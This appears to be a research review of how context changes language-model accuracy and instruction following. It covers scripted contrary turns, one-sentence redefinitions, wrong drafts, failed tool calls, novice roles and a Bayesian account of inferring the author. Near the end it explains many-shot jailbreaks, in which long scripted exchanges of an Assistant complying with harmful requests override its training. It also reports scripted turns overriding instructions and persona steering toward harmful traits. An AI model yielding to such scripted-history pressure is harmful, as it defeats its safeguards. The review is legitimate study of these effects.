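Asking a model what it will do is an imperfect substitute for testing it. In a separate run of the fixed-output conditions, the researchers asked models this question just before the final turn. Models predicted correctly in 83.5% of trials, but always predicting the pattern would have scored 73.2%, because they followed it that often. They also underestimated how often they would follow the instruction, expecting to do so in 14.3% of trials and doing so in 26.8%. Llama 3.3 predicted it would comply 14% of the time and complied 93% of the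 time. Asking the question also changed some models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance rate fell from 41% to 14%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%.

### A reversal from one sentence

A single sentence, rather than a run of scripted turns, may be enough to reverse an instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) did this in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*. They told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, such as "letter" as "mouse", and measured the probability of each as the next word in "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over 870 ordered pairs built from 30 words, the instruction lowered the probability of the original word (here "mouse") from 18% to 2% and raised that of its replacement ("letter") from about 0% to 59%, so the model was clearly applying it.

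The researchers then placed one sentence between the instruction and the question, without explanation. An ordinary sentence such as "The mouse eats crumbs" made "mouse" the preferred word again, and so did a sentence that suggested the opposite redefinition by using "mouse" where "letter" belonged. "The letter eats crumbs", which uses the words as instructed, left the preference largely unchanged. When the instruction was instead to read "mouse" as "letter", the ordinary sentence about a mouse weakened the instruction's effect without reversing it.

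None of these sentences had much effect without the instruction, which is evidence against the simplest explanation, that a word becomes more likely because it has just appeared. In a smaller test on 56 pairs, the ordinary sentence raised the probability of "mouse" by 10 percentage points on its own and by 34 when it followed the instruction. The instruction in that test applied "for the rest of this conversation", so nothing in its wording implied that it had expired.

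Goworek and Dubossarsky tested one mid-sized model on one artificial task, and they measured which word it would produce, which may differ from how it interpreted the word. Their result still adds to the scripted-turn experiments by showing that an ordinary, correct use of a word could cancel an instruction to use it abnormally. The effect depended on how the sentence related to the instruction. A correct answer under a novice role conflicts with the role in a similar way.

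### From style to competence

None of Camassa and Shiller's conditions varies how much the model is supposed to know. Two of them involve personas, but a formal academic and a chatty friend can both name the capital of France without breaking character.

A model can adopt the style of a less able role without lowering its competence. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) told seven models to answer school maths problems first as a pupil who was weak at maths and, separately, as a strong one. OpenAI's o1 wrote different reasoning for the two pupils, scoring 2.7 on a scale of contrast from 1 to 3, but it got 99% of the answers right as the weak pupil, the same as with no role. A model that keeps to an instructed style through 20 contrary turns may therefore never have lowered its competence.

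When a model is given a novice role but expert exemplars, the exemplars and the model's training both favour the expert answer, and only the instruction favours the novice one. The scripted-turn results include a similar conflict, in which the instruction was to say that the earth is flat but the demonstrations were "The earth is round". Instructions opposed by both the demonstrations and the model's training prevailed less often than instructions that training supported, at 23% against 33% for the factual pair and 18% against 32% for the pair about helpfulness. This suggests that a novice role should give way sooner than an instruction that the model's training supports. No condition tests this inference, and the much weaker effect in longer answers makes it less secure.

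The strongest objection is that correct answers are hard to copy. A model that has seen "EU" ten times can continue the pattern by repeating it, but after five solved fraction problems with different answers, it has to infer that the pattern is "answer correctly" and then do the sum to reach 11/12. Varied output protected most models against contrary demonstrations, and it might also protect the novice role. The study doesn't resolve this, because the scripted reply never varied within any of its short-answer conditions. It does show that a copyable pattern can override both an instruction and the model's training. When the demonstrations repeated "The earth is flat," models followed the instruction to state that the earth is round in only a third of trials.

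Correct answers also contradict a novice role less clearly than "EU" contradicts an instruction to say "USA", because even the weak ten-year-old gets some fractions right. A model could treat five correct answers as ones the child happened to get right, and still get the sixth wrong. But a sixth correct answer would also fit the role, which makes it easier for the model to follow the examples instead. It is hard to predict which effect would be larger.

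The scripted-turn study also put its instruction in a user message, whereas developers usually put a role in the system message, which models learn to prioritize over user messages.

An explicit request for wrong answers sometimes overrides the trained default. The largest model in Farajidizaji and Raina's study usually complied with such a request, so it would be a good subject for an experiment with expert exemplars.

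### Experiments with low-ability roles

No published experiment appears to give a model a novice role, add expert exemplars and measure the effect on its accuracy. Senthil Kumar and colleagues came closest by adding a single worked example to a low-ability role, but their example showed a weak pupil getting a problem wrong, so it supported the role.

They ran each condition three times on 100 word problems from GSM8k, a set of school maths questions. The role described a middle-school pupil who makes careless errors, lacks confidence, counts on fingers and gets frustrated, and it asked for realistic mistakes. An earlier one-sentence version had not changed the models' output. The added example contained faulty logic, hesitation and a wrong final answer, and the prompt introduced it as the way a student at this level would answer. The last column below gives the share of the limit undone,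 omitting models whose accuracy the role lowered by less than two points.

| Model | No role | Weak pupil | Weak pupil with flawed example | Share of the limit undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 62.0% | 0.55 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% | −0.87 |
| Claude-3.5 | 99.0% | 74.0% | 93.3% | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 68.6% | – |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 0.15 |
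| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 88.0% | 0.48 |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% | – |

One example of a wrong answer in the prompt lowered accuracy further for Llama3.1-70B and GPT-3.5-turbo, as expected, but raised it for four other models. GPT-4-turbo's increase is too small to be meaningful on 100 questions. Claude-3.5's increase is large and reversed about three-quarters of the role's effect.

Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that any example, correct or not, may weaken a low-ability role. They never gave the weak pupil a correct example, so their data can't show whether correct examples have this effect. The models may instead have copied the example's hesitant manner without its errors. Contrast scores rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.0 for Claude-3.5 and from 2.5 to 2.7 for GPT-4o, so the two pupils' answers looked at least as different as before while the weak one's became more accurate. The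 researchers also noticed that models playing the weak pupil, especially o1, often made a mistake and then corrected it.

When Claude-3.5, playing the weak pupil, reviewed its own answer against the role and revised it, its accuracy fell to 27.0%. When the researchers added any of three descriptions of the pupil's race, accuracy after the same review was between 88.3% and 91.0%, so a detail with no bearing on maths removed most of the limit. The missing experiment with expert exemplars therefore needs a control that uses irrelevant text of similar length. If the exemplars raised accuracy by the same amount, the rise would show that the model had picked up their level only if accuracy stayed low with the irrelevant text.

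Evidence from real conversations supports the findings from the scripted turns, though less directly. Xu and colleagues took moments when a simulated pupil had shown knowledge it should not have had, and asked the model the teacher's last question again. In the subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat broke the pupil's profile in 61.7% of cases when it saw only that question. The rate was 88.3% when the researchers replayed the earlier conversation as chat messages, 90.0% when they pasted it into the system message, and 70.0% when the model wrote new replies to the earlier questions. In a fifth-grade science lesson, the rate was 21.6% with the question alone, 37.3% with the chat messages, 47.1% with the system message, and 33.3% with new replies.

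So the history seems to have mattered whether or not it was presented as the model's own past messages. However, it contained a teacher's prompting and a child's partly wrong answers, not expert examples, and Xu and colleagues do not claim that it caused the leaks. They also chose cases in which the pupil had already leaked with the history present, which made them more likely to find leaks with the history again.

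In many settings, a role that limits competence does not lower a model's accuracy, so expert exemplars would have nothing to restore. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports the accuracy of six OpenAI models on medical licensing, Cambridge and SAT exam questions, with no role and in the role of a weak student. The role lowered accuracy in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and exam, by at most 2.9 percentage points, and raised it in the other 11.

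Information about a real student's level doesn't necessarily help. On the Brazilian science exam, Jiang and colleagues compared a plain student role with one that added a profile drawn from the student's own record. They ranked the real and simulated students by accuracy and averaged the gaps between them. The profile reduced the average gap only from 0.43 to 0.41. Its effect may have been small because it was a description rather than a series of scripted turns, such as the few repetitions of "EU" that could overturn a direct instruction.

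A direct test would need a role that lowers the model's accuracy. Claude-3.5 scored 74.0% as the weak pupil and 99.0% without the role, which left 25 points for exemplars to restore. The test would use the same questions with the role alone and with the role plus correct exemplars, flawed exemplars, or irrelevant text. If correct exemplars restored no more accuracy than flawed ones, the model would be responding to the presence of an exemplar rather than the level of competence it displayed.

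## Examples of mistakes and their effect on accuracy

Suppose a prompt asks a model to add fractions correctly but gives five worked examples that are all wrong, starting with 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. This reverses the conflict in the novice role. If the model is then given 2/3 + 1/4, both the instruction and its training should lead it to the correct answer, 11/12, and only the examples should lead it to a mistake. If the model fails on sums it would otherwise get right, the examples must be the cause.

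It is harder to tell how the examples cause the mistake. The model may copy something specific from them, such as the answer 2/5 or the method of adding the numerators and then the denominators. It may infer that the writer is bad at fractions and continue as that writer would, perhaps with a different beginner's mistake. Or the examples may distract it, as any confusing text might. The difference matters for role-specified limits because only in the second case has the model taken a level of competence from its context.

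### Bugs and random labels

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained further on programs from GitHub. Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained subtle bugs, such as counting one step too many, than when it did not, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap.

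The researchers argued that Codex had learned to continue programs the way they continue on GitHub, so it would follow confused code with more confused code. This is close to the weak-author explanation. They also considered whether the bugs were so unusual that they distracted the model, but thought this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of similar bugs. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't test the distraction explanation.

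*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, classifies the Codex result as "unwanted imitation". But it notes that larger Codex models still wrote more correct code after buggy prompts than smaller ones did. The gap in accuracy between clean and buggy prompts could therefore grow with model size without any increase in imitation. If, hypothetically, a small model fell from 20% to 15% and a large one from 60% to 45%, the gap would triple, although both models would have lost a quarter of their accuracy.

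A single bug can cause a much larger drop in accuracy without lowering the quality of what the model writes. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) took correct solutions to short programming problems and reversed one operator in each, for example by changing a plus to a minus. They cut each program off after the change and had four models finish it. Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt passes all the tests, was between 41.1% and 54.9% when the opening was correct and between 0.5% and 3.1% when it contained the bug. Models given no opening did better than those given the buggy one, at 3.9% to 9.3%.

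Dinh and colleagues then read samples from the best-performing model. In 90% of them, the model had not reacted to the bug and wrote much the same ending as it had without the bug. These endings failed the test because the researchers had kept only changes that broke the original solution. The model was adding a competent ending to a faulty beginning. If it had inferred a weak author, it would have changed its ending, so this inference can't explain most of the failures, and neither can copying or distraction.

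Wrong examples don't always do harm. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) replaced the correct labels in examples for classification and multiple-choice tasks with random ones, and accuracy barely fell. The examples still helped by showing which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and what format to use. This counts against the weak-author explanation, since someone who labels texts at random is clearly bad at the task. But random labels are a weak sign of incompetence. When there are two labels, about half of the random ones are right by chance, and the wrong ones follow no rule that a model could copy, whereas the five fraction sums are all wrong in the same way.

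### Earlier mistakes in a running total

Models often get worse as a task goes on, which could be an effect of their own accumulated mistakes or of the growing length of the context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the two with a task that needs almost no skill. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the user gives one word, and the model adds its value to a running total:

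$$S_t=S_{t-1}+D(k_t)$$

where *k*ₜ is the word given in turn *t*, *D* is the dictionary and *S*₀ is 0.

The score for each turn depends only on the latest addition, so one mistake doesn't automatically count against the model in every later turn. Suppose the first three words are worth 12, −30 and 7, so the correct totals are 12, −18 and −11. A model that answers −8 in the second turn and −1 in the third has made only one mistake, because −8 + 7 is −1.

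Accuracy per turn still fell over successive turns. Of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested, all but the two smallest were almost perfect in the first turn. Even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

To find out why accuracy falls over many turns, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Even with no wrong answers in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so a long context reduced accuracy by itself. At the same length, accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. They call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones. Larger models lost less accuracy to context length but were no less prone to self-conditioning. Three models with more than 200 billion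 parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy also fell as the share of errors rose.

Copying an earlier answer can't explain this, because the total keeps changing and an old one is rarely right or even close. The error-free histories rule out length as the cause. The result fits the weak-author explanation, and Sinha and colleagues suggest something like it when they describe a drift "toward a personality that makes errors". But the wrong totals might instead distract the model, since they contradict the dictionary, and that could disturb the calculation no matter who made the mistakes. An experimenter could check this by attributing the wrong totals to someone else, or by showing the model mistakes in an unrelated task such as spelling. If spelling mistakes also made it worse at addition, the weak-author explanation would be much stronger.

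Thinking models, which are trained to write out their reasoning at length before they answer, did not show the effect in this task. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting a model to reason step by step did not have the same result. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had steered the thinking models towards solving the task rather than continuing the text. They also noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

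Removing the earlier answers helped ordinary models too. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when given only the most recent turns. This works for a running total, where each step needs only the last result, but would fail on a task that depends on much earlier information. Asking models to recheck their previous total helped less. It improved the Gemma3 models' accuracy in the early turns, but the extra text used up their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The thinking models barely benefited and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

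Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents, models that carry out tasks in several steps, and looked for runs in which earlier mistakes had led to more mistakes of the same kind. They found this pattern in roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on an online shopping test and 48% on a simulated household test. They judged only failed runs, by hand, and their judgements can't separate the effect of seeing a mistake from the difficulty of the task that caused it.

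### Repeating the answer in the context

Copying is easiest to detect when the context contains a wrong answer to the same question the model has to answer. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) introduced such answers in two ways in *Pigeonholing*. In one, the user added a wrong guess to the question. In the other, the model answered after several scripted turns in which the user repeated the question and the assistant gave the wrong answer without being corrected.

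On 43 problems about the geometry of shapes, the accuracy of three commercial models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) fell by an average of 39% after a user's wrong guess and 37% after the assistant's wrong answers. On programming problems, it fell by 45% and 36%, though the researchers had chosen problems that each model had already failed once.

A separate test examined the kind of mistakes seven smaller models made. For each four-option science question in GPQA Diamond, the researchers picked one of the three incorrect options at random as the wrong answer. If a model's mistakes were unrelated to that answer, they would match it a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of each model's mistakes that matched it.

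| Model | After 2 assistant turns | After 5 | After 10 | After a user's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 45 | 94 | 98 | 35 |
| Gemma2-9B | 70 | 90 | 99 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 58 | 65 | 75 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67 | 83 | 90 | 61 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66 | 80 | 90 | 77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 72 | 77 | 74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87 | 90 | 94 | 47 |
| No influence | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |

Nam and colleagues summarise the share as above 75%, which is close to the average of the 28 figures, but the figures vary widely. Gemma2-2B's mistakes after a user's guess matched the guess about as often as expected by chance, while nearly all of its mistakes after ten assistant turns were repetitions.

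A model that was confused, or imitating someone bad at science, would have no reason to prefer one wrong option over the other two, so the high figures show copying. The model could still be inferring that an author who has given the same answer ten times will give it again, but that inference does not depend on the author's skill. The copying is more striking because the user keeps repeating the question, which people usually do when they are not satisfied with the answer.

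Correct answers had a similar effect. The researchers gave the commercial models a working solution to each of five programming problems and asked for a solution 50 times per problem. Before seeing any solution, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote between 3 and 45 different programs per problem. When the scripted assistant had given the working solution five times, Sonnet wrote the same program all 50 times on three of the five problems. So a model can copy an answer without treating it as evidence of weakness.

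Being able to solve a problem does not protect a model from copying a wrong answer to it. On GPQA Diamond, the smaller models' accuracy on a question before they saw a wrong answer was only weakly related to their accuracy afterward. When researchers included wrong answers in the context during reinforcement learning, accuracy in such contexts was 43% to 60% higher than after the same training without them, but the models did not become reliably better at correcting their own mistakes over several attempts.

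### Failed actions and error messages

In most of these experiments, the context doesn't indicate that the earlier answer was wrong. An agent that uses software tools usually does get this information, because the program that runs it adds each failed call and its error message to the transcript. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this helps six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) in a simulated office with tools for contacts, calendars and files. Seeing the failed call and its error message made the models more likely to repeat the call. Its probability, out of four possible calls, rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

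Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the office had recorded the call. This divides the change into two parts:

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,\text{error})}{P(a\mid C)}=\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,\text{neutral})}{P(a\mid C)}+\log\frac{P(a\mid C,a,\text{error})}{P(a\mid C,a,\text{neutral})}$$

Here *a* is the failed call and *C* is the context before it. The first term on the right is the effect of having the call in the transcript, and the second is the effect of adding the message that it failed. The second term should be negative if the message works as intended. For SmolLM2-360M, one of the six models, the total change was 18.62, with a first term of 16.08 and a second of 2.54. Overall, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the effect.

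In another control, the transcript showed a different call failing, and most of the effect disappeared. If failure in general had made the models act like incompetent agents, or had distracted them, any failed call should have had a similar effect. The experiment is therefore the strongest evidence here for copying over the other two explanations, but it covers only very small models. In SmolLM2, the one family tested in several sizes, the larger models copied less, but Gumaan warns against extending the trend to much larger models.

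An instruction not to repeat failed calls hardly changed the probability of repetition. Gumaan also let a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters work freely on 24 tasks. Exact repeats of earlier failures made up 31% of its failed calls without the instruction and 24% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model completed 58% of the tasks with the instruction and 42% without it, but Gumaan leaves the reason open.

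Changing the transcript reduced repetition more. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, and a note saying only that the first attempt had failed worked about as well. Deleting every trace of the attempt worked worst, and the model repeated the exact call 80% of the time. The model always chose its most probable output, so it made the same call when given the same context.

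### When the model knows the draft is wrong

Small models might repeat a mistake because they read error messages poorly. Stronger reasoning models can examine a wrong solution and reject it, but this does not always free them from its influence. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 such models one or two incorrect drafts of a solution and told them to check each draft before writing their own. The tests covered competition maths, science, code and puzzles. The researchers kept only problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, and they collected 16 answers to each. These are some of the results, in per cent correct, for 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American maths competition:

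| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

Most of the open models lost 10 to 20 points on competition maths, while the commercial ones lost far less. One wrong draft lowered average accuracy across four competitions by about 2 to 3 points each for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by about 33 points for GPT-OSS-20B. Each competition has so few problems that a loss of 2 or 3 points is hard to distinguish from none.

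A difference between the tasks probably explains why these losses seem to conflict with the finding that thinking models avoid self-conditioning. A thinking model that keeps a running total can ignore its earlier answers, and the Qwen3 models' reasoning did not mention them. Cheng and colleagues told their models to read and check a full solution to the same problem, so the models could hardly ignore it. Thinking may protect a model mainly by letting it start over.

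The drafts also affected the structure of the models' attempts. The researchers studied this with the Game of 24, in which a player makes 24 from four numbers, using each once. Any solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, and the tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of changes that turns one tree into the other. For example, with the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, a wrong draft might be (8 − 2) × 4 + 6, which makes 30. The attempt (8 − 2) × 4 − 6, which makes 18, is one change away from that draft, while the correct solution 8 + 4 + 6 × 2 is several changes away. After seeing a wrong draft, models produced attempts that were closer to it than those they made without one.

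This suggests that the models copied a method rather than an answer. Distraction alone would not make their attempts resemble one particular draft. It also doesn't explain the loss of accuracy well, because correct drafts generally improved the models' results, so having an extra solution in the prompt wasn't harmful in itself. The experiment doesn't rule out that the models inferred a weak author, who might well stick to a bad approach.

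In another version, the prompt said that the draft was incorrect and told the model not to copy its answer, but accuracy still fell on most of the tests, with a general knowledge test as the exception. In responses where the model itself correctly judged the draft to be wrong, the two Nemotron models mostly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B did not recover. On problems from the 2024 AIME, it got 28.5% right after rejecting the draft, compared with 51.9% with no draft. The two figures cover different mixes of problems, but selecting responses that correctly rejected the draft should have favoured the first figure.

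Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start from scratch whenever it found a draft wrong. With one wrong draft, its accuracy on the 2024 problems rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below 51.9%. The training also made the model worse at using correct drafts. A developer who wanted a model to resist bad examples but learn from good ones would face a similar trade-off.

### Novice examples used on purpose

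If mistakes in the context can lower accuracy, a developer might try to use them to simulate a student, but the results so far are poor. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, used about 2,000 real online chats in which a tutor helped a middle-school student with a maths problem. Each method had to predict the student's next message. The researchers checked whether the simulated student made the same mistakes as the real one and measured how far their wording overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1.

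| Method | Same mistake | Overlap in wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, instructions alone | 0.022 | 0.165 |
| GPT-4.1, personality profile | 0.031 | 0.177 |
| GPT-4.1, one retrieved dialogue | 0.032 | 0.194 |
| GPT-5 mini, with reasoning | 0.009 | 0.217 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.066 | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0.082 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1, summary of this student's chat | 0.187 | 0.211 |

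Adding one example dialogue raised the share of mistakes matched from 2.2% to 3.2%. The researchers gave the example an advantage by choosing it for its similarity to a summary of the chat they wanted to predict. The example brought the model's wording a little closer to the student's, but the model still gave mostly correct answers and so made few mistakes that could match. The model's messages also remained too long, averaging 10.9 words compared with 4.1 for real students.

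The experiments on copying make it less surprising that the model did not pick up mistakes here. Nam and colleagues put a wrong answer to the same question into the context, and Cheng and colleagues used a wrong solution to the same problem. The retrieved dialogue came from another chat, so it was unlikely to contain a wrong answer that the model could reuse. It was at most evidence that the student was weak, and a single dialogue seems to have been poor evidence of that, or at least too little to overcome the trained default. This would also fit the experiment by Senthil Kumar and colleagues, in which one flawed example made several models more accurate when they played a weak pupil.

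The model reproduced the most mistakes when it was given a summary of the student's behaviour in the chat, which could reveal the mistakes in advance, but it still reproduced fewer than one in five. Fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, reproduced only 8.2%, but with a model far smaller than GPT-4.1, so it may be worthwhile for developers who have enough real dialogues. Some mistakes may be impossible to predict, because a student who makes a slip might not make it again a minute later. Scarlatos and colleagues say that the highest achievable score is unknown.

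The reasoning method had the lowest match of all, at 0.9%, although its wording was the closest of the prompt-only methods. It also used a different model and longer instructions, so reasoning may not have caused the low match. But if reasoning helps models avoid unwanted mistakes, it could also make them avoid the mistakes a developer wants.

Balog and Bakken's random errors reproduced the pupils' average score but not which questions the pupils found hard. Matching one learner's actual mistakes is harder still. If a pupil gets 30 of 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, and a model also gets 30 wrong but at random, both will be wrong on about nine of the same questions. If each question has three equally tempting wrong options, they will choose the same one on about three. The model then has the same score as the pupil but reproduces about a tenth of the pupil's mistakes.

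Examples of a pupil's mistakes can lower a model's accuracy without making it answer as that pupil would. A model that copies an answer from the examples only repeats a mistake the pupil has already made. If the examples distract the model instead, its mistakes may not resemble any pupil's. The model comes closer when it infers that a weak pupil wrote the answers, but weak pupils differ, and a few wrong answers rarely show which one wrote them.

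Examples of mistakes are most promising when a pupil's mistakes all follow one rule. Five sums that add the numerators and then the denominators contain everything the model needs to answer 3/7 for 2/3 + 1/4. It could produce this answer by copying the method, without representing how a ten-year-old thinks. It might then apply the rule even where the real child would not. For 1/2 + 1/2, the rule gives 2/4, but a child may well know that two halves make a whole.

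## Why context changes competence

Two of the explanations for mistakes after bad examples also apply to improvement after good ones. Five correct fraction sums might raise a model's chance of getting the sixth right because the model infers that a capable person wrote them, or because it copies a pattern from them. Both could be true of the same model, since the first describes what a good predictor of text would do and the second describes a mechanism inside the model that researchers can find and switch off. They lead to different expectations, because an estimate of ability should reflect all the examples together, while copying can depend heavily on one.

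### Estimating who wrote the answers

Suppose that only two kinds of author could have written the text, an expert *E* and a novice *N*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds between them after *k* exemplars:

$$\log\frac{P(E\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)}{P(N\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)}=\log\frac{P(E)}{P(N)}+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{P(x_i\mid E)}{P(x_i\mid N)}$$

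The left side is the log posterior odds for the expert. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, which reflect everything before the first exemplar, including the role. Each term in the sum is a log likelihood ratio comparing how probable the exemplar *x*ᵢ would be from an expert and from a novice. De Wynter's formula has the same form but adds up evidence about the answer itself, whereas this one adds up evidence about the author, whose ability then determines the chance of a correct answer.

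In an example with invented numbers, a role makes a novice author 20 times as likely as an expert one. The novice answers 40% of questions correctly and the expert answers 95% correctly. Each correct exemplar multiplies the odds for the expert by 0.95/0.40, or 2.375. After three correct exemplars the novice is still the more likely author, but after four the odds are 1.59 to 1 for the expert.

| Correct exemplars | Odds for the expert | Probability of the expert | Chance that the next answer is correct |
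|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 5% | 43% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 22% | 52% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 61% | 74% |
| 6 | 8.97 | 90% | 89% |
| 8 | 50.6 | 98% | 94% |

The last column averages 95% and 40%, weighted by the probability of each author. Four examples make the expert the more likely author despite the role, but accuracy is still noticeably below the expert's 95%.

A wrong answer shifts the odds much more than a correct one. The expert gets 5% of questions wrong and the novice 60%, so one error divides the odds in favor of the expert by 12, which cancels the effect of almost three correct answers. After four correct examples and one wrong one, the chance of a correct next answer is only 46%.

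Solved problems should also override a role fastest when they are far above its level. Overturning the same role takes 56 correct answers if the problems are so easy that the novice gets 90% of them right, but only two if they are so hard that the novice gets 5% right.

The calculation also assumes that whoever gives the next answer wrote the examples. Five sums in the teacher's handwriting are no evidence that the child can add fractions. If a model estimates ability, the same sums should have less effect when the prompt attributes them to someone else, which would be easy to test.

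### How well the rule fits a real model

The best quantitative test of this idea uses attitudes instead of abilities. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 chat exchanges, each asking whether it would say a certain statement. The scripted replies followed one of five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist or someone who believes life has no meaning. "Yes" suited the persona for half the statements and "No" for the other half, so the model could not match the persona by repeating one word.

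The researchers also changed the model's internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering. They subtracted the model's average activity on one set of answers from its average on a contrasting set, and added some multiple of the difference while the model was reading the prompt. Their equation for the odds *o* of the persona combines both influences:

$$\log o = b + a\,m + \gamma\, n^{1-\alpha}$$

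Here *n* is the number of exchanges, *m* is the strength of the steering, and *b* is the log-odds with no exchanges and no steering. The researchers fitted *a*, *b*, *γ* and *α* to the model's average behaviour. If *α* is 0, every exchange adds the same amount, as in the simple rule. If *α* is between 0 and 1, each new exchange adds less than the one before. They included this discount because earlier work had found that a model's predictions improve with context length according to a power law, so the improvement levels off.

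The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for *n* gives the crossover point:

$$n^{*}=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the worked case, *b* is about −3.0, *γ* is 0.865, and there is no steering. If the exemplars' effects simply add, the crossover is at 3.5 exemplars, so the fourth overturns the role. With an *α* of 0.5, which is also an invented figure, it takes 12 exemplars.

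The researchers estimated the equation's constants from some steering strengths and used them to predict the model's behaviour at others. Across the five personas, the predictions correlated with the results at 0.98 on average. Predicted and observed crossover points correlated at 0.97. The equation fitted two other models of similar size almost as well, although the correlation for crossover points was lower for Qwen-2.5-7B, at 0.91. Llama-3.1-70B adopted the personas after only a few exchanges, while the smaller models often needed more.

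Bigelow and colleagues stress that behaviour can change suddenly near the crossover, because a small change in log-odds has its largest effect on probability there. How sudden the change looks depends partly on the scale of the graph. In the worked case, the probability of the expert rises from 10% to 90% between about one and six exemplars under simple addition. With an *α* of 0.5, the same rise occurs between one and 36 exemplars. This slower rise would look abrupt on a logarithmic axis, but gradual to a developer who added one exemplar at a time.

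A high correlation also doesn't show that the model was estimating anything about an author. The same equation fitted with a correlation of 0.96 on a task with no persona, in which the examples swapped the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. A model can learn swapped labels without inferring anything about who swapped them. The fit is good evidence that examples add up in favour of some hypothesis, but much weaker evidence about what the hypothesis is. The experiment also didn't test how a model weighs four correct answers against a mistake, because every persona exchange agreed with the persona.

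The researchers also did not vary a role stated in words. Such a role would most naturally belong in *b*, because it is present before the first exemplar. Enough exemplars would then override any role of finite strength, because the evidence term keeps growing. In Camassa and Shiller's study, Llama 3.3 70B still followed instructions after 50 contrary turns. To fit that result, the equation would need either very strong prior odds or a very small *γ*. It allows both, so it can describe such a model more easily than it can explain why the model keeps following instructions.

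### Where the prior odds come from

Marks and colleagues explain the prior with their persona selection model. Pre-training gives a model a probability distribution over the characters who might be writing. During post-training, every rewarded reply is evidence about which of them the Assistant is, and characters who would have given that reply become more probable. The result is still a distribution, and the text of a prompt narrows it further. On this view, the trained default is a starting assumption that the author is helpful and capable, which both roles and exemplars can update.

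The same reasoning applies to many-shot jailbreaks, which are prompts with a long series of scripted exchanges in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests. Marks and colleagues interpret these exchanges as "overwhelming evidence that the Assistant complies with all requests". A long run of expert answers under a novice role could work the same way.

Evidence from a role and from a set of exemplars can add up only if both act on the same internal quantity. The closest support comes from research by Chen and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues describe. Chen's team found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. System prompts, in-context examples and further training all moved models along the same directions. These traits are not levels of skill, though a tendency to make things up is fairly close to one.

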